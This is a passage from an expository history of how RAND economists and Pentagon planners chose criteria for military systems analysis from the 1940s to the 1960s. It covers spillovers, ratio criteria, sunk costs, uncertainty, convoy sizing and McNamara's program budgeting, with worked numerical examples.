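A simple model shows how this happens. A department has a budget M to divide between unit 1 and unit 2, so x₁ + x₂ = M. The units produce results worth B₁(x₁) and B₂(x₂). Unit 1's spending also has a spillover, s(x₁), a gain or cost that falls outside the unit and does not appear in its accounts. The department wants to make the total as large as possible:

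V = B₁(x₁) + B₂(x₂) + s(x₁)

Since x₂ = M − x₁, moving one more dollar to unit 1 changes the total by B₁′ + s′ − B₂′, where each prime denotes the effect of one extra dollar. If both units have diminishing returns and both receive some money, the best split is the one at which this change is zero:

B₁′ + s′ = B₂′

Because unit 1 ignores s, a department that relies on the two units' own accounts will divide the money so that B₁′ = B₂′. Unit 1 then gets too much if the spillover is harmful (s′ is negative) and too little if it is beneficial.

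Suppose the budget is $10 billion and each unit turns x billion dollars into 20x − x² points of military value. Each billion that unit 1 spends also does 8 points of harm elsewhere, perhaps because its bases tie up ports that other forces need.

| Unit 1 / unit 2 budget ($ billion) | Unit 1's result | Unit 2's result | Spillover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 7 | 51 | 91 | −24 | 118 |
| 5 / 5 | 75 | 75 | −40 | 110 |

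The best split gives unit 1 $3 billion. If the department relies on the units' accounts, it will move to an even split. Unit 1's reported result then rises from 51 to 75 and the sum of the two reported results rises from 142 to 150, but the true total falls from 118 to 110. The department's task is easier in this example than in practice because everything is measured in the same points, which Alchian and colleagues had said nobody could do. A real department might not know that the harm came to 8 points per billion, or that there was any harm.

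McKean described several spillovers that the machinery firm could overlook. If the delivery department bought trucks, the firm might have more choice of where to build new plants. Other departments might pay more for rail transport because they could no longer fill a whole car. The firm could also advertise on the sides of the trucks. None of these effects would show up in the delivery department's costs. McKean compared this to a factory that burns soft coal and does not pay its neighbors' laundry bills.

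Equipment already in stock causes similar mistakes. If the firm has idle trucks, their cost is what the firm could get by selling them or, if another department could make better use of them, their value there. Their original price is irrelevant. A business has market prices to guide it. McKean thought the question mattered more in government, particularly in costing military operations, where there is often no market to consult.

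Hitch's example of lightly armed interceptors shows a related error, judging a component without considering the cost of the system around it. Suppose that each interceptor costs $1 million over its life, including $20,000 for armament, and that doubling the armament raises its chance of killing a bomber from 50 to 73 per cent. An office responsible only for armament might refuse, because its spending would double while killing power rose by less than half. But a commander with $100 million can have either 100 lightly armed interceptors or 98 heavily armed ones. If each meets one bomber, the light force will kill 50 and the heavy force about 72. These costs are invented but have the proportions Hitch described.

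### Uniforms and rifles

Economists' usual remedy for a spillover is to make whoever causes it pay for it. In the example of the two units, the department could deduct eight points from unit 1's total for every billion it spent. Unit 1 would then count the harm as its own loss, and the two sets of accounts would lead to the right split.

The Defense Department was already trying something like this in the early 1950s. The Navy sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units that had once requisitioned them free, so that users would remember that these things had other uses. McKean thought the arrangement worked when the price brought the buyer's interests into line with the department's. If soldiers buy their clothing out of an allowance, they will look after it, as the department wants. If they had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might make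 choices that were bad for the department.

McKean did not explain the difference, but the model suggests a reason. A soldier who takes care of his uniform gets most of the benefit himself, but most of the benefit of a good rifle goes to his comrades and his country, so he would tend to spend too little on it. A price corrects a spillover only if someone has already worked out its size and direction, which for weapons means knowing what they are worth in war.

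### When a part can stand alone

The same equation shows when a unit can safely make its own choice. The choice must make no difference to anyone else (s′ = 0), the unit must have the right budget, and its criterion must rank its options in the same order as the organization's would.

Danskin (1966), in *On Suboptimization*, set out the mathematics for the Center for Naval Analyses, which did research for the Navy. When the total is the sum of what two groups of systems achieve, an analyst can find the best plan for each group at every possible budget and then choose the best division of the budget between them. The method also works for some contests in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. It can fail when one side must commit first and the other can see its plan before responding.

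Danskin gave an example with three systems, here called A, B and C. The best plan for the side that moves first puts 46.5 per cent of its resources into A, nothing into B and 53.5 per cent into C. He then treated A and B as a separate problem, giving each side the resources it had devoted to that pair in the full solution. The first side's best plan now put 43.4 per cent of its total resources into A and 3.1 per cent into B. An analyst who worked on the pair alone would have bought some of B, which the overall plan left out. The results differ because the opponent can shift effort between the pair and C in the full problem but not in the separate one. Governments are often the side that moves first, since they build bombers and bases over many years while their rivals watch.

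Hitch had no formula for finding problems that analysts could study separately, and he called it an art. One example he thought suitable was how to extend the range of bombers based in the United States. The Air Force could build bigger bombers, refuel smaller ones in the air, or combine the two. He thought this choice had no major effect on air defense, operations in other theaters or international politics, so analysts could reasonably look for the option that destroyed the most targets within the strategic bombing budget. His condition was that the Air Force had already decided to keep part of its force at home and independent of overseas bases. That was a political decision, and someone had to make it before analysts could safely study the range problem on its own.

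An analyst could try to avoid suboptimization by studying everything together at the highest level, but Hitch warned that for everything he added to a study, he would have to leave something else out. Scientists had made nearly all their progress by working on narrow problems and ignoring the rest. An engineer looking for a material that can withstand the heat of a rocket engine gains nothing by considering whether the next war will be large or small. Hitch was a little concerned that many of the best designers at aircraft companies were producing systems analyses instead of aircraft. By 1960 he put more weight on the danger of studying problems too narrowly, and wrote that analysts might often be unable to help with low-level problems unless they also worked on high-level ones.

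### Convoys and ships in harbor

The choice of convoy size shows that a criterion can improve on an earlier one and still be incomplete. The wartime authorities had come to favor large convoys because they judged them by the share of ships lost instead of losses per attack. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's 1946 Navy report on the submarine war, covers 114 convoys that crossed part of the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys lost about one ship each on average, whether they had 10 to 29 ships or 50 to 69. Larger convoys also allowed the Navy to concentrate its escorts and aircraft. Sternhell and Thorndike estimated that, for the same total traffic, 90-ship convoys would lose only about 9 per cent as many ships as 30-ship convoys.

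Larger convoys are safer, but they keep ships in port longer because ships must wait for the convoy to assemble and the docks become crowded. Sternhell and Thorndike gave the example of a ship that spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90. They put the loss of cargo at 20 per cent, the same as if submarines had sunk a fifth of the fleet at once. The round trip grows by 20 per cent, from 25 days to 30, so the fleet actually carries a sixth less. The larger convoys are worthwhile only if they save a comparable number of ships.

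Sternhell and Thorndike applied the same test to convoying itself. On American coastal routes in June 1943, ships in convoy carried only 69 per cent of what they could have carried by sailing independently, because they waited in port and then traveled slowly. Independent ships would carry more at first, but submarines would sink them faster. If losses per month at sea were 20 per cent for independent ships and 4 per cent for those in convoy, the convoyed fleet would be carrying more each month after about three months, and would have delivered more in total after six or seven. The right choice therefore depended on how long the war would last, which analysts could not determine by studying submarines. *ASW Part II*, another part of the same report by the Navy's analysts, describes antisubmarine warfare as only a means to a higher purpose, keeping the ocean open for transport.

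Ten years later the same problem came up in a public exchange. In May 1956 Bernard Koopman, a mathematician from the wartime antisubmarine group, gave an address on fallacies to the Operations Research Society of America, and Hitch replied. Koopman had suggested judging a defensive screen of escorts by its probability of keeping submarines out. Hitch answered that the surest way to keep them out was to leave every ship in harbor. If the analyst added a rule that ships must sail, the best screens by this criterion would be extremely dense. Each would need so many escorts that there would be few screens, perhaps too few to move enough shipping across the Atlantic.

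Hitch advised analysts to be wary of any criterion that needs one constraint after another to avoid absurd results. Each constraint removes one bad answer, but the analyst has to foresee that answer first. If a criterion keeps needing constraints, this suggests that it leaves out the purpose of the operation, in this case getting supplies across the ocean.

Koopman also separated two uses of a formation, protecting ships and hunting submarines, and proposed a measure for each. He would then identify the efficient formations, those that no other formation beats on both measures, and let the customer choose among them. Hitch thought that an analyst could sometimes do better by finding a common unit for the two purposes or by inventing a new formation that was nearly the best at both. Wohlstetter's team had done something similar with bases when it found a system that remained good under many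 assumptions.

### How analysts chose in practice

Hitch agreed with most of what Koopman said, and asked why analysts made such mistakes so often. His immediate answer was that they had no theory to guide them. In 1953 he had suggested economic theory as a source, and that year *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* applied standard economic tools to the army, as he had recommended. In 1956 Hitch was disturbed that most practitioners did not seem to want a theory. He suspected that they avoided the subject because it involved value judgments and so did not feel like science. Their journals were full of articles on mathematical techniques, and of case studies in which analysts chose the criterion casually and reported it just as casually.

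In his experience, a study's results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model, to which analysts gave so much attention. He cited a recent study of airport parking lots as an example. He offered no survey to support this judgment, but it agrees with what happened to Paxson, whose preferred bomber depended on how he counted losses.

Hitch had complained in 1953 that analysts chose criteria casually. He also saw them fall into two of the fallacies that Koopman had described. "Authorititis" was letting the customer choose the criterion. "Mechanitis" was writing down every plausible measure, having a computer optimize for each, and recommending whatever came out best most often. Some analysts combined the two by handing all the conflicting answers to a customer who understood their implications even less than the analysts did.

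Hitch found these habits inexcusable, which is hard to reconcile with his advice the year before that analysts should report which system suits which aim when decision-makers hold different values. McKean suggested a way to hold both positions. The customer describes his general objectives, and the researcher chooses the proximate criterion that represents them. A general can say that he wants to protect shipping without knowing whether the number of submarines that penetrate a screen is a good measure of protection. But the two choices cannot always be separated. In the example of the factories and airfields, an analyst who chooses a measure that counts an airfield double also chooses which kind of war the country will be better prepared to fight.

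Koopman blamed some of the worst fallacies on measuring effort in money, but Hitch guessed that analysts went wrong even more often by refusing to do so. Scientists and engineers, he thought, preferred tangible quantities such as man-hours or tons of steel, even when these were poor measures of what an operation cost. He suspected that prices were part of the reason the American economy was more efficient than the American military. He did not want money used everywhere, and thought it irrelevant to Koopman's examples.

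Hitch was impatient with casual choices of criteria, but he could not offer a method for making good ones. He said that analysts did not know how to find the best criterion but often knew enough to tell a good one from a very bad one. In 1955 he admitted that RAND had mostly learned which criteria to avoid. The rules were negative because an analyst can reject a criterion by finding one case in which it gives an absurd answer, such as the ships in harbor or Wohlstetter's bombers under the Antarctic ice. Showing that a criterion is right would require comparing it with the Social Utility function, which nobody has.

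### Whether judgment escapes the problem

Hitch knew that this record could make people doubt whether systems analysis was worth continuing. He replied in 1955 that nearly all the difficulties, not only the trouble with criteria, lay in the military problems themselves. An officer who decided by experience would face just as many variables and just as uncertain an enemy. Debate could obscure a conflict between two objectives, and Hitch admitted that a clever systems analysis could too, but neither could remove it.

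He also denied that intuition was a real alternative to analysis, because a person who judges intuitively still uses a simplified model of the world, only without writing it down. Sometimes this works very well, as when people at RAND used pins and string to find the shortest route for a traveling salesman among an enormous number of possibilities, although they did not know it was the shortest until mathematicians checked. But intuition can also be badly wrong. Most people think it unlikely that two people in a group of 25 share a birthday, when the chance is better than even.

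Hitch did not claim that computers always outperformed experts. In 1952 CBS used a UNIVAC computer to forecast the election from early returns. The forecast was right, but the experts disagreed with it so strongly that they suppressed it. In 1954 the computer's forecast was badly wrong, and the experts did fairly well.

Hitch's best military example came from game theory. Suppose a country has placed its air defenses as well as it can and then acquires more. Hitch's intuition was to protect undefended targets. According to the mathematics, the country should mainly strengthen the defenses it already had. More defense leaves the enemy relatively weaker, so he has to concentrate on the most valuable targets to achieve anything worthwhile, and the country is already defending those.

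These examples show that calculation can beat intuition once the criterion is settled, which is a narrower claim than the one Hitch needed. The shortest route, the election result and the odds of a shared birthday all have a correct answer by a standard everyone accepts, and even the air defense problem assumes that planners have agreed how much each target is worth. The examples therefore do not show that analysts are better than generals at settling the criterion.

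A stronger argument was that nobody was an expert on every part of a large military problem. Such problems involved several kinds of technology, military operations on both sides, economics and politics, and a person might know one or two of these well. A systems analysis could combine the judgment of many specialists. Hitch believed that designing a good study took less all-round expertise than guessing the right answer without one, but he conceded that in broad problems the case for analysis was "comparatively unproved".

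Hitch's argument does support one reason for writing the criterion down, which is that it makes a study's assumptions easier to criticize. Kenney's staff could attack Paxson's assumptions of a single strike and a small budget because the study stated them, whereas critics of an intuitive decision first have to find out what assumptions it rested on. This helps only if readers look at the assumptions. Hitch noted that it was very easy to choose a criterion that would produce the best system "for the wrong war at the wrong time", and a reader who saw only the recommended aircraft could not tell whether that had happened.

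## The list of wrong criteria, 1960–1964

RAND tried to teach the readers of its studies to check the criterion. In the mid-1950s it began a one-week course for selected Air Force audiences. According to *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), the course was mainly meant to make officers more critical consumers of such studies, not to train technicians. McKean gave the lecture on criteria, and his *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures* (1957) described the common errors in government spending generally.

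*The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), by Hitch and McKean, has a chapter on the criterion problem. They offered no "all-purpose criterion". They thought the right test depended on the decision-maker's alternatives, what he had to take as given, and what could be measured, so much of their advice was about tests to avoid. McKean then wrote a longer list of such tests for Quade's *Analysis for Military Decisions* (1964), which was based on the course lectures.

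### The most effect at the least cost

One error on the list is to seek the most effect at the least cost. Usually no option offers both, because the cheapest course is to buy nothing and the force that does the most damage is often the most expensive. Someone then has to decide how much damage to give up for a given saving. An analyst who claims to have achieved both has made this decision without reporting it. The usual sign is a recommendation in the middle of the range, with no rule to explain why the analyst stopped there.

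*Economics of Defense*, an encyclopedia article that draws on Hitch and McKean's chapter, gives three forms that good criteria usually take. If gains and costs can be measured in the same unit, the analyst should look for the largest surplus of gains over costs. If they can't, the analyst can fix the cost and look for the greatest effect, or fix the effect and look for the lowest cost.

### Ratio criteria

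Dividing effect by cost gives every option a single score, but the ratio can mislead because it ignores absolute scale. In McKean's example in Quade's volume, one system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 200 for $50 billion.

| | Small system | Large system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed | 10 | 200 | 190 |
| Cost ($ billion) | 1 | 50 | 49 |
| Targets per $ billion | 10 | 4 | about 3.9 |

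The small system has the better ratio, but the large one gets another 190 targets for another $49 billion, or about 3.9 for each extra billion. Whether that is worth buying depends on what those targets are worth and what else the money could do, and the ratio measures neither.

The choice would be easy if destroying a target had a price. Let *v* be that price in billions of dollars, the same for every target. The small system then yields a surplus of 10*v* − 1 and the large one a surplus of 200*v* − 50. The large system is better if 190*v* is more than 49, that is, if a target is worth more than about $258 million. Between $100 million and $258 million the small system is better, and below $100 million neither is worth buying. The ratio favors the small system in all three cases. A constant price is also unrealistic. If the threat to 10 targets deters an enemy, the other 190 add little,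 but if deterrence takes 100, the small system may be useless.

McKean had told a joke about this kind of mistake in his 1953 lecture. A motorcycle policeman near Chicago was closing in on a speeding car when the driver, who had rebuilt it to do 120 miles an hour, accelerated. The policeman was judging his progress by the gap between them, so he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped. He got off to see what was wrong and woke up beside the wreck. He could have told from the ratio of the two speeds that the car was much faster, but not how fast he was going himself.

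A ratio of effect to cost ranks options correctly under some conditions. If all the options cost the same, it ranks them by effect, and if they all have the same effect, it ranks the cheapest first. It also works if each option's effect is proportional to the amount spent on it. Suppose option *i* destroys *rᵢ* targets per dollar no matter how much of it the government buys. A budget of *M* dollars will then destroy *rᵢM* targets, and destroying *G* targets will cost *G*/*rᵢ*. The option with the highest *r* therefore destroys the most targets for any budget and meets any goal at the lowest cost.

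In McKean's example, fifty copies of the small system could then destroy 500 targets for $50 billion, and it would be correct to choose the small system over the large one by their ratios. But there would have to be 500 targets worth destroying, and the fiftieth copy would have to do as much as the first.

Weapons often fail this test. Returns may diminish because a force attacks the easiest targets first. They may also increase, as they did in Wohlstetter's base study when more bombers arrived than the defenses could handle. *Increasing Returns in Military Production Functions* (Hoag 1967) took up this second case. A ratio measured for a force of one size may therefore be a poor guide to a larger or smaller force of the same type.

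The options must also not affect one another. *Inadequacy of Cost Per "Kill" as Measure of Effectiveness* examines a ratio that analysts commonly used to compare parts of a defense system. The ratio often works when the parts operate separately, but can mislead when they interact. In an example with invented figures, 50 bombers attack at high altitude and 50 at low altitude, and existing interceptors shoot down 80 per cent of the high ones. The commander can spend $50 million on either missiles or guns. The missiles would reach the high bombers before the interceptors and shoot down 40 of them, at $1.25 million per kill. The guns would shoot down 20 low bombers, at $2.5 million per kill.

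The guns are the better purchase, even though the missiles cost half as much per kill. Without the missiles, the interceptors would have shot down 40 high bombers. With the missiles in place, the interceptors have only 10 left to attack and shoot down 8, so the whole defense stops 48 bombers instead of 40. With the guns it stops 60. The missiles cost $6.25 million for each additional bomber stopped.

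*Economics of Defense* also warns against ratios of some of the gains to some of the costs, such as those in Paxson's bombing study. These are worse than McKean's two-system ratio, which at least counts the whole cost.

Ratios remained in use after 1960. According to *Cost/Effectiveness*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in October 1963, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara defined the term as "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay". He also asked for each system's accuracy, its ability to penetrate enemy defenses, and the number and weight of its warheads, so he may not have ranked weapons by the ratio alone. Quade (1971), in *A History of Cost-Effectiveness*, reported that analysts had largely stopped writing effectiveness and cost as a fraction and that practitioners recognized most of McKean's pitfalls. Quade had spent years teaching them to recognize these pitfalls and was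 judging partly from the better studies, so ordinary studies may have improved less.

### The wrong objective and the wrong scale

An analyst can avoid ratios and still aim at the wrong objective. McKean compared this to a football player who makes a brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal. Wohlstetter warned that an objective can be too narrow, such as the highest value of one performance measure, or so broad that it is empty. Analysts can easily make the first error because speed or range is easier to calculate than its contribution to a war. The second error leads to studies that start with national security as the objective and then rank the options by something else.

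The objective may also be of the right kind but set at the wrong level. In an invented case, aircraft can move a division overseas in 10 days for $3 billion, and ships can move it in 30 days for $500 million. If the study requires delivery in 10 days, only the aircraft qualify. If it allows 30 days, the ships are preferred because they cost a sixth as much. A study that tests only one deadline makes the choice look technical, although it depends on whether arriving 20 days earlier is worth $2.5 billion. The analyst can make this clear by varying the deadline and showing how the cost changes.

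*Economics of Defense* traces such errors to common planning habits. Some officials treat military "requirements" as needs to be met at any cost, while others treat a budget ceiling as fixed, however much the country could gain by exceeding it. Others draw up priority lists, with perhaps a laser first, a supersonic bomber second and a better camera third. Such a list does not show how much to spend on each item. It might mean that the laser should get all the money, that it should get money until another dollar would achieve nothing, or only that it should get more than the bomber. The article instead proposes moving resources whenever the gain would exceed the cost. This advice is sound but requires a way to value the gain.

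### Past costs, leftover value and time

Analysts often get cost wrong because they read it from the accounts instead of asking what a decision would change. Money already spent is a sunk cost, and no choice made now can recover it. Suppose that system X has already cost $4 billion to develop and needs another $3 billion, while system Y would cost $5 billion from the start. Both would do the same job for five years. An analyst who counts all the money spent on each program will compare $7 billion for X with $5 billion for Y, and recommend Y. But the $4 billion has been spent whichever system is chosen, and X would cost $2 billion less from now on. The opposite mistake is to insist on finishing X because so much has been spent on it, even when another system would do the same job for $2 billion.

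Analysts also have to consider salvage value, which is what the equipment will be worth at the end of the period studied. If Y's equipment would then be worth $2.5 billion for other missions and X's would be worth nothing, Y's net cost falls to $2.5 billion and it becomes the cheaper system. The Air University had made a similar complaint about Paxson's study, which gave no value to bombers that survived the first strike. The original price is irrelevant, as it was for McKean's idle trucks. If a weapon has no market, someone has to judge what its best remaining use is worth.

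Y's new advantage depends on counting future sums at full value. A sum due in five years is worth less than the same sum today, because the country could use the money in the meantime. Economists therefore discount future sums, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 10 per cent a year, $2.5 billion in five years is worth 2.5/1.1⁵, or about $1.55 billion, today. If the other costs are all due now, Y's net cost is $3.45 billion and X is cheaper again, so the recommendation has now changed three times without any change in either system.

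Military capability is harder to discount than money. A study that compares two forces only as they will stand in 1966 gives no credit for being ready in 1961. But nobody has a satisfactory rate for trading the ability to deter a war in 1961 against the same ability in 1966. *Economics of Defense* therefore recommends stating the capability required in each year and discounting only the costs. This makes the comparison possible, but it rules out any trade between years, even if accepting a slightly weaker force in 1961 would pay for a much stronger one later.

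Discounting only the costs can also favor risky projects. Most people would apply a higher discount rate to a risky proposal, which makes sense when the rate reduces uncertain gains. But if the study has already fixed the gains, the higher rate reduces only the costs. Suppose a safe program and a risky one each cost $10 billion in ten years' time. Discounted at 5 per cent, the safe program costs about $6.1 billion in today's money. Discounted at 15 per cent because of its greater risk, the other costs about $2.5 billion and looks 60 per cent cheaper. *Economics of Defense* concludes that analysts must equalize the risks first.

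### Uncertainty

Even careful cost forecasts could be very wrong. Hitch (1960) said in *Uncertainties in Operations Research* that early estimates for new military equipment were typically too low by factors of two to twenty. Analysts commonly replaced each unknown with a best guess and then treated the guesses as facts.

Hitch's example of ten best guesses, each 60 per cent likely to be right, shows the danger of studying only the most likely outcome. All ten guesses being right is the single most likely combination, but it happens only about 0.6 per cent of the time. On average four of the guesses will be wrong, and the analyst will not know which ones.

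Analysts had two general rules for making decisions under uncertainty, and Hitch objected to both. One is to maximize expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. This requires probabilities, which analysts can estimate well only for events with many similar cases, such as rain or natural death. It also requires a value for each result. Analysts can seldom measure that value, so they tend to average a physical quantity such as targets destroyed.

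Hitch said that nobody who had thought about this substitution for five minutes could defend it. Suppose one system is equally likely to destroy the enemy twice over or fail completely, while another is certain to destroy him once. Both have the same expected destruction. But destroying the same enemy a second time is worth little or nothing, so the first system's extra destruction does almost nothing to make up for its failures.

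Probabilities are doubtful when they depend on an opponent's choices. The chance that a base will be attacked, for example, depends partly on how well the Air Force defends it, because the enemy can look for the weakest one. An analyst who assigns that chance before choosing the defenses ignores the enemy's ability to respond to them.

The other rule is minimax, which Hitch called "max-min". The planner chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Game theorists had developed this rule for two-person zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Hitch thought it could be "outrageously conservative" against nature, which does not try to harm the planner. It could also keep a planner from exploiting an enemy's mistakes.

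His more serious objection was that a thermonuclear war would not be zero-sum. Both sides would prefer no war to mutual destruction, so deterrence could serve them both. A planner who thinks only about limiting the worst the Soviet Union could do will miss this common interest. He may also keep secret what he should reveal. In a zero-sum game a player gains nothing by revealing his plans, but a country that has protected its bombers from surprise attack wants the enemy to know that the protection works, without learning details that would help him defeat it.

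Hitch advised analysts to spend less effort choosing between unsatisfactory options and more inventing better ones. He did not propose a third rule. In the following hypothetical example, systems A, B and C cost the same, and the figures show the number of targets destroyed.

| System | Allies grant bases | Allies refuse bases | Average at even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 55 | 10 |
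| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | 45 |

Between A and B alone, A is better by expected value at even odds, and B is better by minimax. A has the higher average whenever *p*, the chance that allies grant the bases, is above 40 per cent, and the analyst could argue about that probability indefinitely. C does better than both by either rule. The choice still depends on *p*, since A has the highest average above about 64 per cent and B below about 11 per cent, but C has the highest average between those values, so people with widely different estimates of *p* can agree on it.

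If no such system exists, the analyst can look for cheap insurance against the case his preferred option does not cover, and calculate its cost. He can also recommend paying for more information. Hitch's example was a choice between two missile guidance techniques when nobody knew which would turn out better. He would keep developing both a while longer, and he thought analysts could show that this apparent indecision saved money and time.

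### Fixing one side at several levels

RAND's practical rule for criteria was to fix either the budget or the objective, then repeat the comparison at higher and lower levels, because the ranking of the options can change with scale, as it did with the bomber formations.

The War Department had used the method in 1886 to choose a 12-inch gun for coastal defense. According to Quade, its board first compared the guns by the ratio of shot energy to cost, which made a steel gun only 0.8 times as good as a new American cast-iron one. The board was not satisfied and ordered a comparison at equal power. A cast-iron gun designed to match the steel gun cost 0.8 times as much, and a steel gun designed to match the cast-iron one cost about 20 per cent more. Fixing the objective at either gun's power therefore ranked the guns in the same order as the ratio.

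The repeated comparison had settled which gun gave more power for the money, but the board did not regard that as a gun's whole purpose and recommended steel anyway. It had no evidence about how long cast-iron guns would last, noted that leading European nations had tried and rejected them, and thought that ordering them would delay the American steel industry. Durability was a military quality that the measure of effectiveness had left out, and the effect on the steel industry was a spillover.

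Repeating the test is most useful when the same option wins every time. The example below uses invented designs and gives the number of targets a force could destroy at three budgets.

| Budget ($ billion) | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 50 | 120 | 200 | 220 |

If design 3 were not available, the government would have to choose its budget before it could choose a design. Design 3 destroys more than the other two designs at every budget in the table, so it dominates them. People who want to spend $1 billion and people who want to spend $50 billion can agree on it, as long as the study has left out nothing important. The table does not show which budget is right.

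Complete dominance is rare, and becomes rarer as the analyst adds more budgets, objectives and possible wars. Hitch thought it was much easier to find a system that dominated the one already planned than one that dominated all others. An analyst can support such a finding with an *a fortiori* comparison, by making assumptions that favor the rival and showing that the preferred system still does at least as well. Hitch said analysts did well to get the direction of an improvement right and its size roughly right. He thought they were often fooling their customers or themselves when they claimed to have found the best possible system.

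The criterion also has much of its effect before the final comparison. According to *Economics of Defense*, analysts repeatedly redesign the options during a study. They may add decoys that raise capability at little cost, or move an expensive Arctic installation somewhere cheaper. The article suggests that this redesign probably contributes more than the final comparison. A bad criterion can therefore eliminate a good option early. Repeating the final comparison at several budgets cannot recover that option, and a reader who sees only the finalists will not know it existed.

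### The budget and the objective

The rule does not show which budget or objective is right. *Economics of Defense* illustrates this with two capabilities, shooting down enemy missiles and retaliating after an attack. Analysts can sometimes work out every combination that a given budget will buy. They can then discard the inefficient ones, as Koopman proposed to do with formations. But many combinations remain, and choosing among them requires a value for each capability. People do not generally agree on these values. Even the most valuable combination might be wrong for the country, because the budget might be too large or too small.

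The mathematical appendix to Hitch and McKean's book, by the economist Alain Enthoven, starts after someone has settled the criterion. The standard method for such problems shows what this involves. Suppose a budget *M* buys *x*₁ missiles at price *c*₁ and *x*₂ bombers at price *c*₂, and that *E*(*x*₁, *x*₂) is the effectiveness of the combined force. If returns diminish and the best force includes some of each, then at the best mix

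*E*₁/*c*₁ = *E*₂/*c*₂,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the gains from one more missile and one more bomber. If the two sides were unequal, the planner could do better by moving money to the weapon with the higher gain per dollar.

At the best mix, the common value is the effectiveness that another dollar would add. As with the 3.9 targets per extra billion in McKean's example, the government can use it to see what more money would buy, but not to decide whether to spend it. The government also cannot use the equation to check whether *E* measures the right thing. If *E* is the number of factories destroyed when the country's main concern is deterrence, the solution will still be the best force for destroying factories.

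McKean's list also includes applying a good test to the wrong problem, an error that makes this limit easy to miss. A test that has worked well for one decision becomes the natural choice for the next. Quade gives the example of five proposals for an all-weather fighter. Analysts could properly ask which would be the most effective for a fixed budget. But that test could not show that the best fighter was worth buying, because the study compared it only with other fighters and not with other uses of the money. Quade recalled that when military budgets were expanding, the question of whether to develop a new fighter at all "just didn't come up very often".

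## Systems analysis and program budgeting under McNamara, 1961–1968

In the 1950s RAND's economists advised the Air Force but had no say in how the government divided money among the services. That changed in 1961, when Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense. He had done statistical work for the Army Air Forces during World War II and had just become head of the Ford Motor Company. He made Hitch his comptroller, in charge of the defense budget. Alain Enthoven, who had written the mathematical appendix to Hitch and McKean's book, became Hitch's deputy for systems analysis. In 1965 Enthoven's staff became a separate office and he became an assistant secretary.

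The Secretary's power over the budget was also fairly new. As Hodgson (2010) explains in *Deciding to Buy*, a 1958 law first gave the Secretary control over how money was divided among the services, and McNamara served long enough and had enough support from the President to use it.

Shortly before Enthoven left RAND, *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) compared a military service under the old system to a college student whose father decides which of his requests to pay for. The student has no fixed income to divide between law books and a car, so he asks for each separately, and what he gets depends partly on how much he asks for. Similarly, the services submitted "requirements", and budget officials and Congress struck out whatever seemed unnecessary. They rarely asked whether the same money could do more if spent differently. Enthoven and Rowen wanted to keep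 rivalry among the services, because it gave each one a motive to criticize the others' plans and to notice dangers they had missed. They also wanted a central staff that could choose among the alternatives the services proposed.

### Budgeting by mission

McNamara and Hitch built the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) to make such choices possible. The old budget covered one year at a time and listed what the money would buy, with little connection to military missions. Under PPBS the Pentagon also sorted its activities into ten programs, including strategic forces, general purpose forces, airlift and sealift, and intelligence and communications. A plan projected costs and manpower for five years and forces for eight, so officials could see the later expense of a project that looked cheap in its first year.

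McNamara explained his choices in Draft Presidential Memoranda, which set out the forces he recommended, what the services had proposed, and his reasons for any differences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, could comment on the drafts. According to Hodgson, nobody had asked for their opinion on the budget before 1961.

The program categories also determined which weapons counted as substitutes. The Navy's Polaris submarines and the Air Force's bombers and Minuteman missiles all belonged to the strategic program, so submarines now competed with Minutemen as well as with other ships. A *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* on general purpose forces placed the Air Force's fighter wings and the Navy's 15 attack carriers side by side. The old budget had not made such comparisons between services.

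But the categories created boundaries of their own. In 1948 Lipp's group at RAND had compared spending on air defense with spending on intelligence, but PPBS put the two in separate programs. Some fighters and missiles assigned to overseas commands had targets in the nuclear war plan, but the 1961 calculations for the strategic program left them out. Each program was therefore a suboptimization, and someone had to compare programs to find out whether money in one would do more good in another.

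### Strategic forces for 1963

McNamara began work on the strategic forces for the fiscal 1963 budget on 20 July 1961, when he asked General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for recommendations on "Central War Offensive Forces". The request fixed part of the criterion by settling which weapons would compete. Lemnitzer (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, accepted these terms and considered how many Minutemen to buy given the other weapons in the package.

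McNamara sent out a draft for comment on 29 August and met the Chiefs on 11 September. They worried about losing nuclear strength as the old B-47 bombers were retired, so he kept five wings of B-47s in service longer. The memorandum, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, reached the White House shortly after 23 September. In it, McNamara made four more choices that helped to determine the ranking.

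He began with the objective. The United States should be able to absorb a Soviet attack, strike back at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, and still hold enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. He rejected "minimum deterrence", which would require only the power to destroy cities, and a "full first strike capability", which would require the power to disarm the Soviet Union. (He later sized the forces mainly by assured destruction, the ability to inflict a stated level of damage after absorbing a first strike.)

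A target list made the objective measurable. Officers under Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey had estimated that there would be 1,350 to 2,200 targets by 1967, including 200 in cities, 150 bomber bases and 400 to 1,100 missile sites hardened against blast.

McNamara then chose to measure effectiveness by the expected percentage of each kind of target destroyed in a hypothetical war that began with a well-planned Soviet attack on American forces at their normal peacetime alert. His staff calculated the results under optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions about how many weapons would survive and work.

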